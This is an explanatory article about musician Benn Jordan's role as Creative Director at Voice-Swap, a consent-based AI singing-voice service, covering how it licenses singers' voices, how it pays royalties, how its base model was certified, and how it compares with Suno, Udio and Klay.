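# Benn Jordan, Voice-Swap and AI voice models built with singers' consent

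## Who is Benn Jordan, and what was Jordan's part in Voice-Swap?

Benn Jordan is an American musician, born in Chicago in 1979, who makes electronic music as the Flashbulb and runs a YouTube channel about sound, technology and the music business. In September 2023 Jordan became Creative Director of Voice-Swap, a service that had opened about two months earlier and uses AI to change a recorded singing voice into that of another singer. Plenty of other software could already do this, often using stars' voices without their permission. The singers on Voice-Swap had agreed to have their voices copied and received a share of the subscription money.

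Jordan has since become a public critic of AI companies that train on musicians' recordings without permission or payment. Voice-Swap gave Jordan a working alternative to cite in that criticism. The strength of the example depends partly on what Jordan did there, which later accounts have muddled.

### Music, file sharing and YouTube

Jordan began releasing instrumental music on small American and European labels in 1996 and has composed for film and television. Dove's 2006 "Evolution" advertisement, which won a top prize at Cannes, used one of Jordan's Flashbulb tracks. According to a podcast biography, *MBP #134 Benn Jordan*, Jordan bought music rights back from record labels, formed a non-profit publisher that later ran a music school in Chicago, and advised Bandcamp, an online shop where musicians sell directly to listeners, before it opened in 2007.

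Jordan's best-known quarrel of those years was with Apple. In 2008, according to an article from the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak that VintageTorrie reposted on a forum, Apple was selling one of Jordan's albums on iTunes without sharing any of the revenue. Jordan responded by making all of the Flashbulb's music free on BitTorrent, a system for copying files between users' computers. (In the podcast biography, the fight with iTunes leads to the Bandcamp work, which cannot be right if the fight began in 2008.) Jordan's label, Sublight Records, had collapsed by then. Jordan bought back the licences, released *Soundtrack to a Vacant Life* independently, and uploaded copies to piracy sites the same day. The copies included a small file in which Jordan explained a relaxed view of file sharing and told listeners where they could send support if they wanted to.

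Jordan also defended file sharing in interviews and criticized copyright itself. "Copyright, in its current state, holds information at ransom for monetary value," Jordan told TorrentFreak in 2010, adding that in literature and education this could amount to class warfare.

This seems at odds with Jordan's later complaint about AI companies. In Marketplace's *How one musician fights back against AI training* (2025), Jordan held that artists should get paid when companies train models on their music, and said of the AI industry that "they've gotten away with it". The two positions are easier to reconcile because Jordan's opponent in 2008 was Apple, which was taking money for the album and passing none of it on, while listeners were welcome to copy the files for free. On that reading, Jordan's grievance has stayed much the same and concerns companies that earn from a musician's work without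 paying the musician. Some tension remains, because in 2010 Jordan was attacking copyright as it stood, and copyright is one of the main tools a musician has against a company that trains on recordings without asking.

Jordan's YouTube channel began as Benn and Gear, with reviews of synthesisers and effects pedals. In *Benn Jordan longs for the days of tech that didn't spy on you*, a 2026 profile for The Verge, O'Brien wrote that the channel had turned towards science and technology investigations about five years earlier. Jordan now runs the whole enterprise as a nonprofit, and many of the recent videos are about surveillance, including security flaws in the camera systems of the company Flock.

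### Voice conversion and the clones of spring 2023

Voice-Swap uses voice conversion, which changes a recorded vocal to sound like another singer while keeping the melody, words and timing. This requires a voice model, an AI system trained to reproduce the sound of one singer's voice.

*DeepDrake ft. BTS-GAN and TayloRVC*, a 2023 Carnegie Mellon University paper by Feffer, Lipton and Donahue, describes how such systems generally work. Someone records a sung line, and the software extracts an intermediate description of the singing. This can include the pitch at each moment and the output of an encoder, a separate network trained beforehand to represent the sounds in a recording (roughly, which vowels and consonants came when). From that description, the voice model builds new audio in the target singer's timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people singing the same note. The performance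 still comes from the person who recorded the line, so any clumsy phrasing carries over into the new voice.

The other common way to synthesise singing is text-to-speech, where the user types the lyrics instead of singing them. Both are much easier than generating a whole song. Feffer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that modelling music in general took new methods, specialised hardware and thousands of hours of training data (the recordings from which a model learns), while modelling a single voice took only existing tools, an ordinary computer and minutes of recordings. Famous singers have released far more than that, so anyone with some production skill could make a model of them.

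Feffer and colleagues reviewed every voice model that users had posted by 31 May 2023 on AI Hub, a Discord server, and found models of nearly 400 artists. Users made more than 100 posts with models in each of the first four weeks of May. Michael Jackson had ten models, and Britney Spears had separate ones for different stages of her career. Uberduck, a commercial site, offered more than 50 artists. These figures count models, not songs, so they are a poor guide to how many fakes people heard, but they show that making these models had spread well beyond the handful of stars who made the news.

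The song "Heart On My Sleeve" did make the news. An anonymous TikTok user called Ghostwriter released it in April 2023 with AI versions of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, without either singer's permission. MusicRadar's *Voice-Swap is an AI-powered platform* reported thousands of streams on Spotify, while Attack Magazine reported millions, presumably across all services. The record company Universal Music Group condemned the use of AI vocals in a statement, and the track disappeared from streaming services.

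By the early summer of 2023, people were evidently also paying for unauthorised voice models, and those whose voices were copied usually got nothing. Fortune (2024) reported on a student, Bansal, whose platform had some 3,000 deepfake voice models. Bansal had told the Financial Times in May 2023 that it was making "a lot", with subscriptions from £1.99 to £89.99. The BPI, the British record industry's trade body, later threatened legal action, and its lawyer, Kiaron Whitehead, spoke of companies "ripping off artists' talent and hard work".

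### The launch of Voice-Swap and Jordan's arrival

Voice-Swap was meant to serve that public with the singers' agreement. Its founders were Dan Stein, a chart-topping producer who records as DJ Fresh and has also held AI engineering and management jobs, and Nico Pellerin, whom MusicRadar described as a software developer. They introduced the service on Twitter on 29 June 2023. MusicRadar explained that it worked like most AI vocal software, except that the singers had authorised the models. Five singers were available at that point, including Angie Brown, who has sung with the Rolling Stones, and Liam Bailey.

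Jordan doesn't appear in the early coverage. In the company's launch post of 1 July, *Welcome to Voice-Swap*, McGlynn (2023) credited the design and development to Stein and Pellerin. Whisky Kicks's *DJ Fresh Launches Voice-Swap.ai* presented the venture as Stein's, with Pellerin as co-founder.

Jordan's name first comes up on 4 September 2023, when McGlynn (2023) announced in *Watch Benn Jordan's new video on AI and Voice-Swap* that Jordan had "joined the Voice-Swap team as Creative Director". Declan McGlynn, a music-technology journalist who handled the company's communications, praised Jordan as an advocate for artists and a clear explainer of complicated problems, and mentioned that Jordan's channel had 267,000 subscribers. That audience must have been a good part of the attraction for a two-month-old service trying to persuade musicians that an AI voice company could be on their side.

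The same post introduced a video on AI voices that Jordan had made as part of joining, featuring Voice-Swap alongside other platforms and techniques. TheTVDB's *How We DRASTICALLY Improved AI Vocals* (2023) lists its length as 18 minutes and its release date as that same day, 4 September. The "we" in the title suggests that Jordan had already been working with the company for some time before the announcement, or at least wanted to speak as part of it. The title doesn't show how long any earlier work had lasted or what it involved.

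On 24 October the company presented its whole team. McGlynn (2023), in *Voice-Swap announces prestigious new team*, named Stein as the new chief executive and the music executive Chris Gilbert as chairman. The team also included Michael Pelczynski, a former SoundCloud vice president who had designed a scheme there for paying musicians according to what their own fans listened to. The team's stated purpose was to create "an ethical AI voice transformation framework". The announcement listed Jordan as a "respected artist and educator", without a job title. Unlike Stein, Gilbert and Pelczynski, Jordan did not supply a statement for it.

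### Founder or Creative Director?

Some later descriptions give Jordan a larger part. *The Fight to Protect Music in the Age of AI* (2025), an unsigned blog post, says Jordan co-founded the company in 2023. The post is careless elsewhere, giving the electricity consumed by a two-week computing job in kilowatts, a unit of power, not energy. The launch coverage and the company's own pages contradict its account of the founding. Voice-Swap's *Meet Our Team* lists Stein and Pellerin as co-founders and Jordan only as Creative Director. Billboard's *Why Voice-Swap Wants to Be an Agency for Artists' AI Voices* (2024) also described the founding loosely, calling the company "founded and led by" Stein and omitting Pellerin.

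Jordan was an early member of the Voice-Swap team, not a founder, but could easily be mistaken for one after becoming one of the company's most visible members. Wieduwilt's *Why is everyone angry about AI music?* describes an episode of the Top Music Attorney podcast in which Jordan and Pelczynski, "both also working for" Voice-Swap, discussed the future of music with the entertainment lawyer Miss Krystle. Jordan also appeared as a "musician, youtuber and entrepreneur" in an hour-long conversation on The New Music Business, a podcast by the musician Ari Herstand. The chapter introducing Voice-Swap runs for nearly 14 minutes, and a later one covers the ethics of AI in music.

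Jordan is on record making videos and speaking for the company's approach, but the day-to-day work is less clear. In its posts of September and October 2023, Voice-Swap did not describe the duties that went with Jordan's title or disclose whether Jordan drew a salary or owned shares. This matters when weighing Jordan's praise of the model, because someone with a title at a company has a reason to speak well of it, and a shareholder would have a stronger one. The company did announce Jordan's connection with it on the day the first video came out.

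### Whether Jordan still holds the post

In June 2026 Voice-Swap's team page still listed Jordan as Creative Director, with a short biography about consulting for Bandcamp and "emphasising ethical practices in AI audio technology". The listing may not be good evidence that Jordan still held the role, because other parts of the page seem out of date. It lists McGlynn as Director of Communications, much the same title as in McGlynn (2023), *Listen to our Music Ally podcast!*, a company post from November 2023. By the time of The Music Business Buddy's *AI Vocals and Voice Swap with Declan McGlynn*, McGlynn was Chief Creative Officer. The page also lists Pelczynski as "Chief Strategic and Innovation Officer", but Nickels (2026), in *Building AI for Music Without Breaking Trust*, introduced Pelczynski in February 2026 as Chief Strategy and Impact Officer, the title Billboard had used two years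 earlier.

McGlynn may have taken over whatever creative direction Jordan used to provide. The newer of McGlynn's two titles is the stronger hint of this, because a small company may not need both a Chief Creative Officer and a Creative Director, though it could have both.

Recent press coverage gives little indication of whether Jordan was still involved with Voice-Swap. Kill switch's July 2025 podcast episode, *how to poison AI music scrapers*, featured Jordan as a musician and YouTuber who had developed Poisonify, a tool that adds imperceptible noise to music to disrupt AI training. Marketplace introduced Jordan that November simply as the musician behind the Flashbulb, and O'Brien did not mention Voice-Swap. Those pieces were about other work, so the omission is weak evidence that Jordan had left. It is equally consistent with a part-time or advisory role that no longer took up much of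 Jordan's time.

Voice-Swap continued to operate under the same name, and in June 2026 its home page, *The World's Highest Quality AI Voices*, advertised more than 250,000 users. Jordan was appointed in September 2023 and was listed nearly three years later, but it is unclear whether Jordan still had an active job there.

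## How does Voice-Swap obtain consent and pay singers?

Voice-Swap asks a singer for two permissions. Its slides for the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (Voice-Swap, 2025) list them as the right to use the training data and the right to use the singer's likeness, meaning a voice that listeners can recognise as that singer's. These rights can belong to different parties, because a record label often owns a singer's recordings. McGlynn told The Music Business Buddy in 2025 that labels have begun asking new artists for AI rights to their voices, and that some argue the marketing clauses in older contracts already grant those rights. He rejected that argument but said that lawyers had given conflicting answers.

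Voice-Swap mostly avoids old recordings by making new ones, though a label might still claim a say in those.

### From the studio to a release

At launch, Voice-Swap asked for 25 minutes of singing or eight unaccompanied vocals, Attack Magazine reported. By 2025 it was asking for 20 to 40 minutes, which let it discard 20 or 30 per cent. The singer has to use the same microphone, room and audio interface throughout, so that the model doesn't learn a change of room as part of the voice. The session also has to cover the singer's whole range, from whispers to big high notes, because the model will handle a style badly if the recordings don't include it.

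On its home page, Voice-Swap promises new recordings for every model, but the wording in the 2025 slides is "in most cases". The exceptions may include singers who have died. Ausrine Skarnulyte (2025), now the company's chief executive, wrote in *Culture Driven -> Technology Applied* that Voice-Swap works with estates as well as living artists.

Voice-Swap then trains the voice model and adds it to a menu of singers. A user uploads a vocal, or has the software separate one from a finished song, and picks a singer. Since September 2024 users have also been able to do this from a plugin inside their music-editing program (McGlynn, 2024, *Introducing the free Voice-Swap VST plugin and custom user voices!*). In either case, the conversion happens on Voice-Swap's servers. The user receives only the converted audio, not the singer's model, so the company can count each use and charge for it.

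Voice-Swap also watermarks the audio with a signal that lets it trace a vocal back to the user who made it. The watermark helps after someone finds a suspicious song, but it doesn't keep the song off Spotify. McGlynn would like streaming services to check each upload's watermark against a database of permissions, but has conceded that this isn't possible today. Voice-Swap doesn't seem to have published tests of how well the watermark survives heavy editing.

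The permitted uses of a voice depend on the singer. Featured artists have established careers under their own names, and include Angie Brown, Liam Bailey and the house vocalist Robert Owens. Anyone can use their voices for demos and experiments, but a commercial release needs a separate licence. The artist sets the price and accepts or refuses the finished track that the user submits. Voice-Swap promises a reply within 48 hours and tells users that artists approve "unless the content conflicts with their values". McGlynn said refusals were rare.

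A producer pays once for the licence, which doesn't include the right to use the artist's name. A producer who wants to write "featuring Angie Brown" on the release has to negotiate that separately. Some artists have liked what a producer sent them enough to go into a studio and sing the part themselves.

Session artists work more like hired studio singers, and users don't need their approval for each song. Until December 2023, every commercial use of any voice required a licence, according to *You can now license our Session Singers' voices for free!* (McGlynn, 2023). The company then dropped the licence fee for its three session artists, Julia Nem, Julia Veinblat and Anthony Russell, and began granting subscribers their licences instantly. It justified the change by citing its new content moderation and its watermarking. Those tools can catch hate speech or identify a user, but they can't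 be used to check whether a singer would have wanted to be on a particular song.

### Voices that users bring

The safeguards are weaker for voices outside the official roster. Since September 2024, users have been able to train their own models, so someone could upload Beyoncé's vocals without her consent. To guard against this, Voice-Swap partnered with BMAT, a Barcelona company that identifies music for rights holders. BMAT compares the uploaded recordings with about 180 million audio fingerprints, and training stops if there is a match.

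A fingerprint identifies a known recording, so it wouldn't catch a private recording of a friend or of a singer who has released nothing. The check also may not always happen. McGlynn described it in 2025 as covering all the audio that users upload for training, but under Voice-Swap's *Terms and Conditions* the company runs such checks at its own discretion and has no duty to verify anyone's consent. Under the same terms, the company relies on the user's promise for a newer feature that makes a speaking voice from a short recording, and does not routinely check who the speaker is or whether that person agreed.

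### Where the base model came from

Even a roster singer's agreement covers only part of what goes into the model. Half an hour of singing can show a system what one person sounds like, but it is probably too little to teach it how singing works in general. That knowledge comes from a base model, which developers train beforehand on many other recordings. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) from SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, a base model learns from large volumes of anonymised files and has no identifiable voice of its own. A singer could therefore approve every use of their own voice while the base model had learned from thousands of people whom nobody had asked for consent.

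Voice-Swap's main evidence on this point is a certificate from Fairly Trained, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies obtain their training data. In the September 2024 post on the plugin, McGlynn wrote that Fairly Trained had approved all the company's models, "including its base model". That seems to be the earliest dated statement about the base model, and it came about fourteen months after the launch. The company may have used the same base model before then, but there seems to be no public account of which one it used or whose recordings that model was trained on.

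In the interview Nickels published in February 2026, Pelczynski described an early decision that the base model "had to be proprietary" so that singers could take their voices into advertising and other markets. But a proprietary model is only one that a company owns, and the company could still have trained it on other people's recordings without permission.

Certification is better evidence. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be licensed by contract from someone entitled to license it, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. Any third-party model that developers build on must meet the same standard, so a company can't pass by licensing its singers' recordings if it uses a base model of unknown origin. Developers must also check their suppliers' rights and keep records of what went into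 each model.

Under the standard, a licence from a record label counts as consent, so a certified base model could include singers who never personally agreed.

Fairly Trained's checks also rely mostly on documents. A company sends in a written submission, answers any questions and is evaluated again each year. Calvo (2024), in *Music and AI to transform the future of hospitality*, a mailing-list thread, wrote that as far as BMAT knew, the certificates were based on declarations and not on technical audits such as fingerprint checks. Calvo was not a neutral observer, as head of innovation at BMAT, which sells fingerprint checks. But Fairly Trained's own account of the process is consistent with the description. The certificate still has some value, because a company caught making a false declaration would lose the reputation it was paying to build, but no outsider appears to have inspected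 the recordings used to train Voice-Swap's base model.

It's less clear what the certificate covers now. In August 2024 Fairly Trained began requiring certified companies to tell users which parts of their systems were certified and which were not, according to RightsTech's *‘Fairly Trained’ debuts tougher standards for ethical AI certification* (2024). Voice-Swap released a text-to-speech service in 2026, and a statement from 2024 can't establish how the company trained it. Voice-Swap's page for business customers still displays Fairly Trained's name. An undated Fairly Trained list of certified companies omits Voice-Swap, but it also omits Kits AI, a voice company that Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* names as certified, so the list is probably old or incomplete.

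### What a singer earns

Voice-Swap has tied singers' pay to how much their voices are used from the start. In July 2023, Attack Magazine reported that singers would get a pro rata share of subscription revenue, based on how much users chose each voice. That October, McGlynn said the singers' share was half of subscription revenue. The April 2025 slides list a "50/50 pro-rata revenue share" at the point of inference, meaning that a singer earns money when a user converts a vocal, even if the song is never released.

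Suppose, with invented figures, that subscriptions bring in £100,000 in a month. Half of that, £50,000, goes into the pool, and a singer with 2% of all use receives £1,000. If that singer is a featured artist who also sells one £500 licence and keeps 80% of it, they earn another £400, or £1,400 in total. The 80% is also an assumption, because Voice-Swap doesn't seem to have published how it divides licence fees. A session artist with the same use would receive £1,000, because users no longer pay to license session artists' voices.

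McGlynn gave a slightly different formula in the 2025 podcast interview. Each time a user spends a credit on a conversion, the singer gets half of what the credit cost. The two formulas give different results because users don't spend every credit they buy, and under the current terms subscription credits expire after two months at most. If users spent only 60% of their credits in the invented month, the singer would get half of 2% of £60,000, or £600. The wording on the slides could fit either formula.

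Voice-Swap's terms also leave it unclear which credits count toward singers' share. They give indicative prices of one credit for a conversion and five for downloading the result. If singers share only in the conversion credit, most of what a user spends on a finished vocal isn't shared with them.

Even less has been reported about equity for singers. In March 2024 Billboard wrote that the company's new payment plan included "a dividend for participating artists", on top of the payment for each use, but didn't explain the term. Dividends normally go to shareholders, so this could mean that singers were to own part of the company, or it could have been a loose word for a share of revenue.

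Singers' share still appears to be half, although the latest sources for that figure date from 2025. Skarnulyte (2026) wrote in *AI Voice Is Entering Its Next Phase. So Is Voice-Swap* in July 2026 that the company pays for a voice every time someone uses it, but did not give a percentage. The current terms leave revenue shares and payouts to separate documents.

### The size of the business

Singers' earnings depend on revenue, which Voice-Swap doesn't disclose, though it does publish user numbers. Pelczynski told Billboard in March 2024 that the service had 140,000 verified users, and the company reported 200,000 that September. *Voice-Swap Secures Strategic Investment Led by Twin Path* (McGlynn, 2025) gives a figure of over 260,000 for October 2025. Growth therefore slowed after September 2024. These figures don't separate paying subscribers from people who tried the service once, so it's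 impossible to tell whether a typical singer makes £1,000 a month or £10.

The October 2025 post announced a funding round led by the investment firm Twin Path, with SFC Capital and the London Co-Investment Fund also investing. It did not state the amount raised. The company planned to spend the money on licensing, infrastructure, and its singing and speech products.

Since then Voice-Swap has moved further towards business customers. It launched Voiceover_Studio, its text-to-speech service, in April 2026, and Skarnulyte now describes the company as infrastructure for authorised voices. Pelczynski said in February that the careful approach had begun to bring in business only in the previous six to nine months, and that the music industry had not yet made a "big plunge" into the technology. One customer was a country star on a major label, whose team got a private speech model for the hundreds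 of radio spots the star has to do. Such work brings in money without subscribers choosing a voice, so the subscription pool may come to matter less.

### More voices, and second thoughts

Adding singers to the pool can reduce what existing singers earn. If Voice-Swap doubled its roster and the new voices took half of all use, the share of the singer in the example would fall from 2% to 1%. Their payment would fall from £1,000 to £500 if revenue stayed the same, but would remain £1,000 if the new voices attracted enough subscribers to raise revenue to £200,000. Paying singers per credit doesn't remove the problem, because a user who spends a credit on one voice can't spend it on another.

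Unlike a sample pack, which contains a fixed number of recordings, a voice model can produce new ones without limit. Skarnulyte wrote in 2025 that careless use on that scale could devalue the original singer's voice. In response, the company keeps paying singers for as long as people use their models, and offers to act as their agent and license their voices to other platforms. These measures are sensible, but they don't guarantee a minimum payment. A singer who helped build a model and earned £600 from it, but lost £800 of studio work to it, would be worse off.

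It is hard to establish whether a roster singer can later withdraw, since Voice-Swap doesn't seem to have published a singer's contract. Removing a voice should be easy, because the model sits on Voice-Swap's servers. Users who share a model of their own voice with a collaborator can already revoke access, which removes it from the collaborator's plugin. Voice-Swap's *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) requires users to stop the affected use if someone withdraws consent. Songs already released under a buyout licence would presumably remain available.

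Training is harder to reverse. Voice-Swap's terms let users consent to the company training its own models on their recordings and later withdraw that consent for future training, but the company does not have to delete or retrain anything it has already made. The roster singers' contracts may have different terms, but for both groups there is usually no simple way to remove one person's recordings from a trained model.

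In July 2026 Voice-Swap began offering creators a downloadable model of their own voice for use in Metamorph, a program from the AutoTune company. If a singer gives that file to someone else, Voice-Swap can't cut off access or count conversions to pay the singer for them, because the model doesn't run through its servers.

In *Revising research practices for singing data collection*, Cotton, Holzapfel, de Vries and colleagues (2026) found much the same problem in three academic datasets of singing. They compared the singers' power over the datasets with their exposure to harm. The singers took part only in the recording and had very little say afterwards over who could use the data. Their exposure to harm had no end date, because new AI systems kept creating uses that nobody could have described to them when they were recorded. Cotton and colleagues recommended giving singers more authority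 over licensing and access, and continuing to involve them after the recording.

Voice-Swap's featured artists already have much of this, because they can refuse a release and they earn from each conversion. Session artists also get continuing pay, but they have given up deciding on individual songs, which puts them closer to the singers in the study. McGlynn has warned artists against signing away their AI likeness forever, because nobody knows what it will be worth or what people will do with it. It would help to know how long Voice-Swap's licences last.

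## What did Jordan argue from Voice-Swap?

Jordan has used Voice-Swap to argue that an AI company can do well by treating musicians fairly. In his account, paying singers for good recordings makes the voice models sound better and costs less than retraining them repeatedly. The singers earn worthwhile money, and the company gets a product people want to buy.

Jordan made these points in pieces, mostly in YouTube videos. The fullest statement may be an interview with Ari Herstand on The New Music Business, published on 3 April 2024 as *All His Music Got Removed From Spotify for "Fraudulent Streaming Activity"*. Much of it was about streaming, but about ten minutes covered the ethics of AI, in addition to the discussion of Voice-Swap. The episode notes list "creating ethical AI models" as a topic but don't give Jordan's reasoning, which is available in writing mainly in other people's reports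 of the videos.

Jordan made the September 2023 video as part of joining Voice-Swap, as McGlynn announced at the time, so Jordan's claims need support from outside the company.

### Better recordings, better voices

According to the one-line description of the September 2023 video on TheTVDB, an online catalogue of video series, AI gets a "massive quality bump" from a system that pays creators for good data. The description reads like Jordan's own blurb, but the site user who added the entry two years later may have written it.

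There is a good technical reason to expect this. Someone who clones a famous singer without permission usually has to start from finished songs. Software can separate the voice from the instruments, but it often leaves traces of them, along with any echo and effects the producer added. A model trained on the result can learn those flaws as part of the voice. Voice-Swap's studio sessions avoid most of these flaws. McGlynn told The Music Business Buddy that they also avoid compression artefacts, which are damage to the sound caused by shrinking an audio file.

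However, the model is better because the recording is clean, not because the singer was paid. A record label with clean studio vocals in its archive could train an equally good model without paying the singer, and a company could pay generously for a bad recording. Payment helps by giving singers a reason to come into the studio and sing what the model needs.

A fair test would be to train two models of the same singer from the same base model, one on a studio session and the other on the same amount of singing extracted from released songs. Listeners would then rate the results without knowing which was which. Neither Jordan nor the company seems to have published anything like this. In October 2023 Voice-Swap said that working directly with singers ensured "the highest quality model output", but that was the company's opinion of its own product. Better software could also explain why AI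 vocals "improved", the word used in the video's title. The video featured other platforms, so viewers may have heard some comparisons, but examples picked by a member of Voice-Swap's team are weak evidence about its rivals.

### What careful data costs

The cost claim comes from *The Fight to Protect Music in the Age of AI*, the unsigned July 2025 blog post that wrongly called Jordan a co-founder. It quotes Jordan as saying that taking care over singers' recordings is easier and "way less expensive" than repeatedly retraining a base model until the results improve. The post doesn't give a source for the quotation, but much of its material matches an April 2025 video, which yewknee's *Poison-pilling Music Files* (2025) identifies as *The Art of Poison-Pilling Music Files*. The remark probably comes from that video.

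According to the blog post, Jordan thought that AI generators had improved very fast and then stalled, with companies spending heavily on retraining for small gains. One example was that image generators still struggled with text and hands. They have since become much better at both, but the claim about cost doesn't depend on that example, because better recordings could be the cheaper way to improve a voice even if retraining also works.

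Whether they are cheaper depends on how many voices need improving. Suppose, with invented figures, that recording a singer costs £1,000 and retraining the base model costs £50,000. If only one voice sounds poor, recording that singer again is cheaper. But a better base model could improve every voice on the service, and recording 100 singers again would cost £100,000, twice as much as retraining. Voice-Swap needs a base model in any case, so careful recording can reduce retraining but can't replace the original training.

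The comparison also seems to leave out royalties. If subscriptions bring in £100,000 a month and singers get half, they receive £600,000 a year, enough for twelve of those retraining runs. A young company can manage royalties more easily than a large bill at the start, because it owes little until customers arrive, but over several years royalties could easily become its biggest expense. Jordan's claim is therefore most plausible for startup costs, though neither Jordan nor Voice-Swap appears to have published actual figures even for those.

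### What the singers earned

*The Fight to Protect Music in the Age of AI* also says that Voice-Swap's vocalists earned more from their AI models than from Spotify. This would be the most persuasive argument for other musicians, but it has the weakest source. The blogger makes the claim without quoting Jordan or giving figures. It may paraphrase the April 2025 video, but Jordan could have made a narrower claim there, such as that some of the vocalists earned more.

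*Poisoned Tunes & Robot Phone Calls to Mom* (2025), an episode of the podcast The FAIK Files from 18 April, discussed the same video within days of its release. Co-host Mason Amadeus reported generous terms (half of subscription income, 80% of licence income and a share in the company's equity) but didn't mention Spotify earnings. Amadeus also said that Jordan had started Voice-Swap, so the episode isn't a very careful source on the company either.

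The other details in the blogger's sentence are also questionable. The blogger gives Voice-Swap 150,000 users, but the company had already reported 200,000 in September 2024. The blogger also writes that the company had no venture capital, which may have been true in July 2025, but an investment firm led a funding round three months later.

Even if the Spotify claim is accurate, singers may not be making much money from Voice-Swap. Session singers often take a flat fee for a recording and get nothing when people stream it. Someone who makes £5 a month from Spotify would need only £6 from Voice-Swap for the claim to be true. Robert Owens, who has been releasing house records since the 1980s, presumably makes more from Spotify and would need more from Voice-Swap.

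A published royalty statement would settle the matter if it gave the median payment as well as the average. Suppose 20 singers share £50,000 in a month. The average is £2,500, but if one popular singer earns £30,000, the other 19 average about £1,050. Voice-Swap doesn't seem to have released such figures.

The company's own pitch has been more modest than the Spotify comparison. In 2024 its team told Billboard that voice models could bring session vocalists additional income. McGlynn told The Music Business Buddy that the company didn't know what to charge for a voice. He said nobody would buy access to a voice model for £10,000, but selling endless new recordings in someone's voice for £10 would undercut the singer.

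### A useful tool or an investment scheme

Amadeus quoted Jordan as saying near the end of the April 2025 video that developing a useful tool "will pay out much higher than developing an investment scheme". Most of the video was about Poisonify, Jordan's tool for disrupting AI training, so the remark may not have been about Voice-Swap in particular. Jordan seems to have had in mind AI companies that depend more on investors' hopes than on customers.

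If the claim is about revenue, the song generators have so far done much better than Voice-Swap. In September 2026, Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026) reported that Suno had more than two million paying subscribers. Voice-Swap had about 260,000 users in October 2025, including people who had never paid. Even if all of them had been paying subscribers, Suno would have had nearly eight times as many. Suno may have raised a lot of money from investors, but its subscribers evidently find it useful, so Jordan's two categories overlap.

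The claim looks stronger when legal costs are counted. Suno agreed in its settlement with Warner to shut down its original model and build a new one on licensed music. A company that gets permission first avoids paying to build its model twice. But Suno had become a large business by the time it had to negotiate, while Pelczynski said in February 2026 that Voice-Swap's careful approach had only recently begun to bring in business. Training first and settling later may well have been more profitable, which would be discouraging for anyone who hopes fairness will win on commercial grounds alone.

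### From one voice to millions of songs

McGlynn has made a broader case for Voice-Swap, telling The Music Business Buddy that the example of a working service that already earns money for artists lets musicians answer technology companies with "this is possible" instead of only complaining. He was answering the claim that licensing would make generative AI too expensive or hold it back. Dmitri Vietze, who interviewed Pelczynski for the podcast episode that Nickels posted, attributed that view to some AI companies and their investors.

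Voice-Swap is good evidence that some AI music tools can be based on consent. The small company found willing singers, built models that people use, and was still operating three years later. But most of the current debate is about song generators, which need far more music from far more people.

A singer on Voice-Swap records for at most 40 minutes. A million three-minute songs would last 50,000 hours, or 75,000 times as long. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the voice model also depends on the music used to train the base model. The base model is the more relevant precedent, since it had to learn from many people at once. But Voice-Swap hasn't said how much music it used to train the base model or what the licences cost, so it is hard to draw any lesson about price.

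Making all the recordings from scratch, as Voice-Swap usually does for its singers, would be impractical for most song generators. At a hypothetical price of £100 per finished minute, 10,000 hours of new music would cost £60 million. Licensing existing music is the practical alternative, but it usually means dealing with the owner of the recording and the owner of the underlying song, and either right may be split among several parties. Even a single converted vocal involves two singers. Voice-Swap's 2025 slides count both the original singer, who supplied the melody and performance, and the singer whose voice replaces theirs.

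Payment also gets harder. A Voice-Swap user picks a singer from a menu, so the company knows whom to pay. A company whose song generator was trained on millions of recordings has no record of which ones shaped a particular result. It could divide the money by a formula, but the shares might be small. If a service with two million subscribers charged £10 a month and put half into a pool, it would have £10 million a month to distribute. Split equally among five million recordings, each would get £2 a month, before labels, publishers and performers divided it. Someone with a large catalogue might still be glad of the money, but we can learn very little from Voice-Swap's royalties about how much they would get.

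Klay, a Los Angeles company, is a closer test. It has built what it calls a Large Music Model, which it trained entirely on licensed music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform*. In November 2025, after more than a year of work with the industry, Klay announced six separate agreements with the recording and publishing arms of Universal, Sony and Warner. Relix's *Major Labels Announce Deal with AI Music Startup* reported that the deals would let Klay train on millions of recordings. This is strong evidence that a start-up can license music on that scale, at least from the major companies. Klay did not disclose the price, and it still needed agreements with independent labels and musicians to cover the rest of the market.

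Klay differs somewhat from a consent-based version of Suno, however, because its planned service lets subscribers rework existing songs, for instance by changing their style, instead of generating new ones from a written request. That makes payment easier, because the subscriber has chosen a particular song, much as a Voice-Swap user chooses a singer.

It has also been slow to reach the public. When Universal announced its partnership with Klay in October 2024, Klay planned to launch a product "in the coming months", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music enters into strategic partnership with AI music startup KLAY*. In September 2026, Axios reported that Warner's chief executive still listed Klay among the partners that hadn't launched their services. Negotiating with so many rightsholders may explain some of the delay, though building a new kind of streaming service would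 take time anyway. Until Klay has paying customers, it can't show whether subscriptions will cover the cost of the licences.

Suno released a song generator with label licences before Klay did. On 9 September 2026 it launched its v6 models in partnership with Warner, BMG and Believe, and said that it would retire the older ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). Suno is much larger than Voice-Swap has ever been, but it found its customers with the earlier models, before it had those licences, while Klay has to find customers after paying for the music.

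## How does Voice-Swap bear on Jordan's criticism of Suno and Udio?

Suno and Udio generate finished songs, with vocals and instruments, from a genre, a mood or some lyrics that a user types in. Jordan's strongest objection is that Udio produced imitations of Jordan's music when given Jordan's name. Voice-Swap also sells imitations of particular musicians, but its roster singers have agreed to this and earn money from it, so it is a close comparison. The comparison is less helpful for Jordan's other complaint, that generated songs compete with human musicians, because a song generator with every licence it needed would still do that.

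### From AI rights to AI detection

Jordan's *PSA*, a three-minute video from 11 December 2024, warned musicians that they were being misled out of their AI rights. Its description called this probably the year's most important message for the artists who watch the channel. Neither the title nor the description identifies who was misleading them. It could have been labels or distributors as easily as AI companies, so the video is weak evidence of what Jordan thought of Suno and Udio at the time.

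Jordan's next video, *Using AI To Detect AI Music* (2025), came out on 5 January and dealt with Suno directly. Music 3.0's *This Could Be The Algorithm That Frees Us From AI-Generated Music* (2025) reported that Jordan had collected 560 of Suno's top songs and found that all but 11 were earning money on streaming services. Because these were top songs, the figure doesn't measure how many ordinary Suno songs end up on Spotify.

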